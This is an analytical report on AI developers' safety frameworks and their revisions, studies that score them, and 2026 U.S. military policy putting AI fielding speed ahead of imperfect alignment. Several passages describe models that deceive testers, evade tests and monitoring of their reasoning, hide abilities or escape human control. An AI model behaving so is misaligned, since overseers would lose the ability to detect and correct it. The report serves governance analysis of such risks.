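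In May 2026 OpenAI added a document for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its published framework under California's SB 53 and also serves as a public summary for the EU. It sorts weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control into three tiers each. These are the tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | It reliably completes complex tasks, though not at the level of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations where testers heavily prompt it to. |
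| 2 | It is about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. |
| 3 | It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects. Monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control. |

OpenAI describes most of these loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it doesn't specify which tier is unacceptable or which safeguards would make a Tier 2 model acceptable. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the framework doesn't include those estimates or a maximum acceptable probability.

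OpenAI handles uncertainty cautiously. It treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to draw out more capability. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. A company that required proof of danger before acting would release more models under the same tiers.

California can penalize a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. OpenAI describes its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. The state may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in that document, such as the one to halt development.

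### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One of them concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave people less time to notice and correct a model's misbehavior. In the February 2025 version, a model reached this level if it substantially accelerated AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. For this level, it removed the example and the dates, and required AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

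Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI give numbers for this threshold. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, and outsiders could not be sure whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's.

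Some readers of Anthropic's policy thought "doubling" might refer to the productivity of its researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace at which AI capabilities improve. If researchers worked twice as fast but had to wait for the same computers, that pace might increase by much less.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 version also let the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. It set no limit on the risk from misaligned models. It described its thresholds for them as illustrations and stated that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". This is at least clearer than promising to keep the risk acceptable without defining "acceptable". The next version, 3.1 of April 2026, materially changed 16 existing commitments, of which Zhu counts 10 as stronger and six as weaker.

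In April 2026, Meta replaced its February 2025 framework and changed the instruction for a model that reaches the "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old framework also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and Meta still requires strong evidence that its safeguards can withstand attack before it releases such a model. But the default has moved from withholding the model to releasing it with safeguards. Meta announced this change plainly in its list of revisions.

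In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. The framework had applied to models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equaled its best rivals.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's commitment to pause became weaker in stages. In 2023 it promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safeguards fell behind. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not provide the ASL-3 safeguards immediately. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance as those safeguards. Zhu counts the new wording as a weakening that Anthropic's changelog did not mention.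 GovAI, however, treats the pause as part of every version up to 2.2, and in 2025 Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model became too capable for its security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the unilateral pause. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. One commitment to delay remains. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

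In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It would continue to set out the risks it thought companies had to address together. It made the change before its models reached the higher levels so that it would not have to break a promise once they did. The policy had always allowed for revision. The 2025 version already provided that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival developed a dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own model would add little to the danger.

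Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also believes that a leading company can improve the others. He reports that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. On this view, a careful company that paused alone would lose its influence while less careful ones carried on. Amodei does want the industry to slow down, and he proposes laws that would set the pace for every developer.

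This is a serious argument, and it is strongest for misuse. If a rival's model without safeguards will explain how to make a nerve agent, a would-be poisoner whom Claude refuses can use that model instead, so the refusal prevents little harm.

This argument is weaker for misbehavior, because each company's models add their own accidents. If two companies each run agents with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 2%. If one company halves its risk and the other changes nothing, the total falls to about 1.5%. A rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own accidents less harmful, though pausing could still be a mistake if customers moved to the careless rival.

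Critics such as Stelling and colleagues also worry that if several companies have competitor clauses, measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Suppose company A relaxes its safeguards because company B released a model without safeguards. Company C can then point to both A and B, and each company can truthfully say that it added only a little to the existing risk.

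Another weakness of Anthropic's clause is that it stops applying when a rival catches up, which is also when the pressure to release quickly is greatest. Anthropic judges for itself whether it still has a lead, and a company under commercial pressure may be inclined to conclude that it doesn't.

Making a promise public makes it harder to break. An employee who wanted to delay a model in 2025 could point to a sentence that required a pause, but in 2026 the same employee would first have to show that Anthropic was well ahead. A defender of the change could reply that a promise the company would abandon under pressure was never worth much, and that the public is better off knowing this in advance.

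In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. On November 30 it used that freedom to pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Risk reports

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has also had to publish regular risk reports covering all its deployed models, with external review in some cases. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, changed the threshold for automated AI research and kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*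 (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November securities filing that it had met this research threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The reports deal with misbehavior much more directly than a list of dangerous abilities does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case on misaligned models from a series of claims. These include:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
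- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- It is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that nobody has found.
- If a model did have such hidden misalignment, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

This form of argument lets a critic challenge one claim at a time. For instance, an outside researcher who found a concealed ability would know which part of the argument had failed. Arguing this way also makes Anthropic consider what a model tends to do and whether anyone would stop it, which a capability threshold leaves out.

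The risk from hidden misalignment depends on multiplying the probabilities in the last two claims, which are given only in words. If "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would work 60% of the time, they would fail 40% of the time. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 then gets a 2% risk of catastrophe, while one who takes it to mean 1 in 1,000 gets 0.04%, which is 50 times lower.

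Anthropic describes its risk reports as quantifying risk. Any numbers in them would still need to be compared with a limit, as a British nuclear operator compares its calculated risk with 1 in 10,000. If there is no limit on the probability of catastrophe, a company can publish a higher estimate each year without breaking a rule.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. The researchers wrote 65 criteria and scored each company from 0% to 100% on every one, for a total of 780 scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

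The table shows the overall results for selected companies and their scores for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers acceptable risk, thresholds and whether a company must stop if its safeguards are inadequate.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
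| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 39% |

No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none described a process for setting it. Several described the outcomes they wanted to prevent, and Meta's list was the most detailed. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage but set no limit on the probability of such harm, and neither did California's law, which used a figure of 50 deaths.

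As the last row of the table shows, a developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined best is 75%. Few companies, for example, have a senior executive whose main job is to manage risk. Banks and nuclear operators have long experience with such arrangements, so AI companies can't justify lacking them by pointing to gaps in AI science.

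Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contain, so a careful company with excellent private procedures would score badly. A company could also score well and then ignore its framework. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without reporting the model's test results, although it had committed to share such results. They also scored whether a company had a threshold but did not judge its quality.

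Some of the scoring is open to dispute. The researchers concluded that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI's limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions seems to be one. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. Anthropic's top score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the pause.

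### Following 710 commitments through their revisions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, tracking 710 individual commitments. For each one, Zhu assessed whether the new version had changed it in a way that mattered, for example by altering its scope, its threshold or what the company must do. If so, Zhu recorded whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, and whether a reader could have learned of the change from the company's own explanation of the revision.

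Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out, so no single developer accounts for it.

The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added, so it does not mean that the frameworks as a whole became 75% weaker, or even that most changes weakened them. If every addition counted as an improvement, the share of weakening changes would fall to 48%. The count also gives every commitment equal weight. Microsoft's switch from reviewing its framework every six months to every 12 counted as one weakening, and so did the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause training.

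Companies often failed to make the changes clear. Eight of the 12 revisions came with some explanation from the company, and these contained 392 material changes, including additions:

- The company clearly announced 140, or 36%.
- It mentioned the general subject of 134, or 34%, without making clear what had changed or in which direction.
- It did not identify the other 118, or 30%, at all.

Zhu's main result, which combines the last two groups, is that companies did not clearly announce 64% of material changes. For example, OpenAI published a list of 12 changes with its 2025 framework. The list includes the competitor clause but leaves out a footnote that ordinarily exempts models derived from one below the High threshold from additional safety measures. It also doesn't mention that OpenAI had removed a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing.

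Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company was loosening its unilateral commitments, but by Zhu's count it did not clearly announce 58 of 86 material changes. One of those 58 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a threshold.

Companies also failed to announce 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference may not be deliberate, since people who write announcements tend to describe the new features they worked on. If a mention of the general subject counts as an announcement, the figures fall to 33% and 30%.

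The study's main limitation is that AI did much of the classification. A Claude model helped with the first classification of all 710 commitments, and Claude models also carried out the checks. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases but had written the rules and knew the hypothesis, and no other person classified the commitments independently. Every classification comes with the quoted text, so readers can check it.

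The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the company had announced the change clearly or only in part. When Zhu reexamined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies had not identified at all fell from 53% to 30%, while the share they had not clearly announced fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies did not clearly announce most changes is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many they left out entirely.

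Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list each material change and say whether it tightens or loosens the framework. California requires developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework, but a general explanation can satisfy that rule without identifying every change. A marked-up copy of the old text would at least show readers where the wording changed. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0.

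## 2026: the Pentagon treats slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect alignment

AI companies have loosened some of their promises, arguing that competitors never made the same ones. In 2026 the Pentagon reasoned similarly about rival countries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy, a six-page memo, on January 9. In it he described military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future", concluded that "speed wins", and told commanders to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

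That instruction comes between two sentences about measuring speed. In the first, Hegseth asks the department to treat adoption rates and cycle time (how long it takes to build, field and improve a system) as "decisive variables". In the second, he orders monthly figures on how fast seven flagship projects deploy AI. He never defines alignment or describes what imperfect alignment might look like.

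In a paragraph about AI, "alignment" more naturally has its technical meaning, but it may instead mean agreement between departments, as it often does in offices. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for plans and policies that agree with each other. On either reading, the memo sets no limit on how often an AI system may misbehave.

Hegseth had already taken a similar approach to drones. His July 2025 memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, classed small drones as consumables, closer to ammunition than to aircraft, and let colonels and Navy captains buy them directly. He also wanted senior officers to overcome the bureaucracy's aversion to risk. This makes sense for a cheap drone that may crash in an empty field, because the worst likely outcome is losing the drone. The 2026 memo extends the same attitude to much more consequential systems. One of its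 seven projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

### Counting speed and use

Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, to track how quickly the seven projects deploy their systems and to rank a longer list of AI projects by "speed and impact". The office must also measure how much people use each system and how much it helps their mission, and which projects get more money will depend largely on these results. It had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which Hegseth means answers free of ideological tuning.

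The memo doesn't call for measuring failures. Officials could count them under mission impact, since an agent that sends ammunition to the wrong port doesn't help the mission, but they don't have to. If one team fields a supply agent in three weeks with one serious error per 100 orders, and another takes seven weeks but cuts the rate to one per 5,000, the first team does better on deployment speed and, for at least the first month, on use. Its higher error rate might not appear in the monthly figures.

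The memo also puts pressure on units that use no AI. The office that evaluates programs will review the funding of any exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. An officer who leaves an unreliable agent out of an exercise may therefore have to defend that exercise's budget.

### Thirty days from public release

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models. The CDAO must arrange with vendors to make them available to the armed forces "within 30 days of public release", and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. He has good reasons, since newer models are usually more capable and an old one may have weaknesses that attackers already know how to exploit. By the time a model reaches the Pentagon, its developer has tested it and the public has had up to a month to find its faults.

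Testers can learn a lot in 30 days about some kinds of failure. If they run 1,000 tasks a day and see no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. This is practical for office work that they can simulate on a computer. To show the rate is below 1 in 10 million, they would need to run a million tasks a day. Live trials against an enemy who adapts take much longer to arrange, and testers can run far fewer of them.

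Each new model also makes much of the old evidence obsolete. If a vendor releases one every two months, testers have to start again six times a year. A commander might sensibly prefer a model that has worked well for months to one released last week. Hegseth ordered the CDAO only to make deployment within 30 days possible, so an official could still hold back a model that did badly in tests. But he wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and he did not specify any test result that would justify waiting.

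### Blockers and waivers

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth orders the department to eliminate blockers to "test and evaluation and certification", along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and permission to connect software to military networks. This could mean removing whatever slows testers down, which would let a test director use the order to ask for more staff or test ranges. A program manager could also use it to ask for fewer tests, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of those policies.

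Hegseth also wants officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" and other "subjective questions" as if the country were at war. This can reverse a decision, as with the ship's gun that might shoot down an airliner. Leaving it on was worth the risk in wartime but not in peacetime, when almost every alarm was false, and a crew that treated peacetime as war would leave it on anyway. Hegseth was writing about fielding AI, not about when crews should fire. Wartime urgency is more reasonable for signing contracts, but the memo does not distinguish between the two kinds of decision.

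The undersecretary for research and engineering runs the monthly Barrier Removal Board, which may waive any requirement that does not come from statute. It may therefore waive the system safety standard, the five ethical principles and the senior review of autonomous weapons, which are all department policy. The board can't waive the federal law that requires operational testing before a major weapons program enters full production, but an AI agent that the department buys by subscription would not normally be such a program.

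Directive 3000.09 lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, and only for urgent military need. The memo does not specify whether the board can also waive the review. If it can, Congress might not be notified. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* applies to waivers "issued under" the department's guidance on autonomous weapons, and a lawyer could argue that a waiver from the board was not issued under that guidance.

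The same undersecretary now has several jobs that conflict. The CDAO has reported to that office since August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The undersecretary therefore supervises the staff who promote responsible AI, and also receives the monthly figures on speed and runs the board that grants waivers. Under the 2023 directive, the undersecretary is also supposed to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous weapons. This arrangement lets one official see both the delay a safeguard causes and the harm it prevents, but it also lets the board waive a safeguard without the agreement of anyone outside the office.

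### At sea

In July 2026 the Navy adopted the same trade-off in its strategy for running AI on warships and with Marine Corps units, as The Decoder reported. The arguments for both speed and caution are unusually strong on ships. A crew under missile attack may have no time to consult anyone ashore, so the ship could be lost if a useful tool arrives a month late. But a ship can spend weeks with a poor satellite link, which delays repairs to faulty software. If an agent handles 200 tasks a day and makes one harmful error in 1,000, it will make an average of 0.4 further errors if the fix takes two days to arrive and four if it takes 20.

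The Navy's risk management guide, issued the same year, requires an officer who can't reduce a risk to an acceptable level to take it to a higher authority. To follow that rule for an AI agent, the officer needs to know what level is acceptable, and a statement that delay is the greater danger does not specify one.

### NSPM-11 asks for speed and reliability

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced Biden's NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance. Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and ordered agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". He also ordered them to ensure, through rigorous testing, that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

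Trump defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. He told commanders to assure it five months after Hegseth told them to accept imperfect alignment. The two instructions are compatible if an AI system can be steerable enough without being perfectly aligned, but neither document specifies how steerable is enough.

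NSPM-11 defines reliability in almost the same words as NIST's AI framework but omits the time interval. NIST borrows the engineering definition, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". Under NSPM-11's version, a system that runs for a day without failing and one that runs for a year could both count as reliable, and an inspector would have no basis for preferring the second. Taken literally, the definition also permits no failures, a standard no large AI system could meet for long.

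NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander needs to know that a vendor can't switch off a targeting system during a battle. But if the vendor discovers that its model is misbehaving, it can't simply shut the model down, as it could for an ordinary customer. It needs the government's approval first, so somebody in government needs to be ready to decide quickly.

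Most of Biden's prohibitions ended when NSM-25 did. Trump kept general bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance and added one on ideological bias. However, NSPM-11 does not require a human to take part in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Other policies may still require it, and Trump ordered a classified annex.

Reactions depended largely on which half of the document people emphasized. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The privacy group EPIC called the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* was more favorable, stressing the updated policies and the recruitment of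 technical staff.

The memorandum does more for safety than the criticism implies, because it sets deadlines. By September 3, officials had to write rules for AI in national security systems that match the civilian rules where appropriate. The civilian rules include testing before deployment and monitoring afterward. By October 3, officials had to submit standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk. But Hegseth's seven projects had to show users their first results by July 9, almost three months before the standard testing methods were due.

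### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

Trump also gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

NSPM-11 requires the new text to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, including the parts on speed and reliability. Trump did not ask for a failure rate, but the Pentagon could add one, or at least explain what the 2023 directive means by reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

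Officials must now review the directive every year. It previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Annual reviews would suit a numerical limit, because officials could tighten it as weapons improved. But officials could also loosen the directive's wording a little each year, and Congress would struggle to judge whether a new adjective had made the weapons more dangerous.

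*Defining Autonomy* also recommends treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. Under the present definition, software that finds and ranks targets is not an autonomous weapon if a person makes the final choice. But if that software wrongly ranks an ambulance first and a tired officer approves the strike in four seconds, the software contributed heavily to the error. A broader definition would subject such software to stricter review. It would also send many more systems to the same few senior officials, who would either need more staff or take longer.

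Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving quickly on drones. On November 30, the officials setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command issued a one-page memo that calls for it to start operating by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the memo's milestones, including guidance for the armed forces by December 4, talks with Congress about new powers by December 31 and a nominee for commander by January 7. None of the milestones Vincent reports is a reliability target for the drones.

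### What a Senate committee proposed

Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but would also put more of the safeguards into law, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes.

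The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also requires features that an inspector could check for without deciding what "appropriate" means. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. The system must record how it selected targets and give operators enough data to monitor it.

The committee would also write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law. Since January, the Barrier Removal Board has been able to waive requirements, but only those not set by statute. If Congress passed the provision, the board would lose any power it has to waive that review.

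Another provision would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Hegseth has already ordered the CDAO to measure use, and the two sets of records together would show how often each system fails in service, provided that units report their mistakes. Incident counts alone would not show this, because 40 errors could be many or few depending on how much people used the system.

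The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions. The department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restored the money, the office would have to test more systems with far fewer people.

The committee would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

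### The value of a head start

None of these documents contains the calculation needed to decide whether speed is worth the risk. In an example with invented figures, engineers could field an AI system today or test it for another 30 days. Each day in use, the system would produce 100 units of benefit, and its failures would do 50 units of harm.

gain from fielding 30 days early = 30 × (100 − 50) = 1,500 units

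Hegseth's instruction would be correct if testing continued in the meantime and engineers installed the same fixes on day 30, because the armed forces would keep the whole gain.

Often, though, fielding a system early also ends the testing, because the testers move on or nobody wants to interrupt a system that people now rely on. If the extra month of testing would have cut failures from 50 units a day to 5, then from day 31 the system fielded early has 45 more units of failure a day than it would have had with the testing.

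time until the gain is gone = 1,500 ÷ 45 ≈ 33 days

The early start becomes a net loss after about nine weeks in the field. Over a full year, the armed forces would gain 1,500 units in the first month and lose about 15,000 in the other eleven.

Even a partial commitment to testing helps. If the testers work at half speed because they also have to support the system in the field, the fixes arrive on day 60 instead of day 30. That delay loses 30 × 45 = 1,350 units, so the early start is still 150 units ahead. If failures do 120 units of harm a day at the outset, early use loses 20 units a day, and the official should wait.

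Even with a benefit of 500 units a day instead of 100, the 13,500 units gained from the head start are gone in 300 days if there is no further testing, and many military systems stay in service for decades.

In a system that runs on commercial models, a new model may replace the current one sooner than that. Suppose a new model comes out every month. One unit always uses the newest model, untested, and loses 50 points of value a day to failures. Another always uses last month's model, now tested, and loses 5. The first unit does better only if the newest model's benefits exceed those of last month's by more than 45 points a day. Some new models might be that much better, but many would not be.

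To apply Hegseth's rule, a commander therefore needs estimates of how much harm a day's delay does, how often the system fails, and how much harm each failure does. Rough figures would often be enough. The commander also needs a rule on testing the system after it enters service.

| Document | Cost of delay | Failure rate | Testing after fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 AI strategy | Ranks delay as the greater risk, with no figure | None | Calls for feedback from operators "within days", but sets no rule on testing |
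| NSPM-11 | None | Defines reliability without a rate | Orders standard methods for testing and for sustaining secure systems |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | None | "Acceptable levels" | Requires monitoring, and new checks when software changes |
| Senate committee's draft | None | None, though its repository would collect incidents | Requires data that lets operators monitor the system |

The rule on continued testing is the closest to being in place, at least for autonomous weapons. Practice is uneven in other military AI. The department had 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to the GAO report. Auditors asked ten parts of the department about one use each. Four said their system had no requirements matching the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight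 Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are too few to represent 378, but the surveyed projects included target recognition and a system to defeat camouflage (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026), where a drop in accuracy could get the wrong people killed.

The Pentagon's responsible AI office is also understaffed. By February, it had filled three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO recommended that the CDAO address the shortage. Seven more salaries would be a small expense for a department that is providing AI to three million people.

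### The case for speed

Supporters of rapid fielding argue that rivals will not wait. Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that competitors were already deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Emil Michael, the undersecretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

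This argument is powerful because losing a war would be much worse than most accidents. If a war would kill 100,000 Americans and fielding a system a month sooner lowers the chance of that war by 1 in 10,000, the earlier start saves ten lives on average, and an official could accept quite a few failures for that. But if the true figure is 1 in a million, it saves a tenth of a life. Nobody can tell which figure is right, so an official who wants to field a system early can choose an estimate that justifies it. The argument also works best for systems that would matter in a war, so a rival's progress in autonomous submarines is a poor reason to hurry an agent that edits payroll records.

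Supporters also point out that people learn a lot about a system by using it. Hegseth wants the armed forces to update AI "faster than the enemy can adapt". A fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks will show up about once every 100 days if testers run 100 tasks a day, but about five times a day if staff use the system for 50,000. Real work also includes situations that testers never imagined. This is a strong argument for systems whose mistakes are obvious and easy to undo, such as a wrong total in a report. It is much weaker for an agent that sometimes leaves a hidden security hole, because users may never notice, and for a weapon that fires on the wrong people, because the harm can't be undone.

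The strongest argument for speed is that people die while they wait for a better defense. When Hegseth issued a directive in October 2026 to speed up defenses against drones, a spokesperson said the country's counter-drone task force would not tolerate slow bureaucracy while the threat moved quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

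Take a base that faces one drone attack a day, again with invented figures. Its present defenses stop 90% of the drones, and each one that gets through kills one person on average. New software would stop 95%, saving 0.05 lives a day, but it would also sometimes fire on friendly aircraft, killing an average of 0.02 people a day. Waiting 30 days to fix that fault would protect pilots, but more people on the ground would die, for a net loss of 0.9 lives. The commander should install the software now and keep testing it.

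### Arms races and established limits

Khlaaf and Myers West criticized this kind of reasoning in 2025, before Hegseth's memo. They argue that makers of safety-critical and defense systems still have to meet limits on acceptable risk that nuclear engineers and others worked out during the Cold War. Governments have agreed on no such limits for AI. Without them, AI companies and some AI safety organizations have argued about risk in terms of an arms race and speculative threats to human existence. Khlaaf and Myers West call the result "safety revisionism", in which vaguer terms and methods replace established ones and the military adopts AI faster under weaker safety and security limits. They think this damages American security and that AI models should have to meet the same standards as other defense systems.

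Engineers who follow the Pentagon's system safety standard rate each risk by severity and probability. Hegseth's memo treats slow adoption as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", a term from AI research, but gives neither rating for imperfect alignment. The memo does not repeal the safety standard, but program managers can now ask the Barrier Removal Board to waive it.

History gives Khlaaf and Myers West some support. Carl Walske set strict criteria for accidental nuclear detonation in 1968, even though the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. A defender of speed could reply that the government also kept older weapons in service for another two decades. Those weapons did not meet the criteria, and fielding them anyway is roughly what a speed-first policy would permit openly.

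Another reply is that the old methods work poorly on neural networks, because analyzing their design and code, as the safety standard requires for the most dangerous software, reveals little about them. If the Pentagon applied that requirement strictly, it might have to exclude such models from many weapons, however well they performed in tests. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably accept that consequence for safety-critical uses. Anyone who doesn't accept it needs other evidence to replace the code analysis. The obvious candidate is extensive testing, which is harder to do when the time for tests is cut.

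### Gallego's questions

On June 12, 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons, or AI that recommends targets, from causing friendly fire. He also asked about protecting civilians in countries that host American forces, and asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm. He requested answers by June 26.

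His main argument is that simple estimates of failure leave out the risk of losing access to foreign bases and airspace, on which American forces depend. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in a host country, its government might withdraw that access, and the United States could lose far more than the weapon was worth. An enemy who understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people.

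In that case peacetime tests would understate the failure rate, because nobody was trying to cause failures. If a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in 10,000 by chance but an enemy finds a paint pattern that fools it half the time, the first figure is of little use. Testers need time to look for such tricks. Hegseth's supporters could answer that rapid updates are also the best defense once an enemy has found one, since a unit that can replace a model in days is vulnerable for less time than one that needs a year. That is true if the new model resists the trick, which testers would have to check.

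Allies may also object to waiting, since a host country whose airfields are under drone attack might prefer an imperfect defense this month to a better one next year. Before agreeing, its government would reasonably want to know how often the system might fire on civilian aircraft. The Pentagon could answer both this and Gallego's question about friendly fire by stating the highest error rate it would tolerate for each weapon and giving evidence that the weapon meets that limit. If publishing the figure would help an enemy, Hegseth could give it to Congress and the host government in secret.

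## 2025 and 2026: decisions that tested the stated limits

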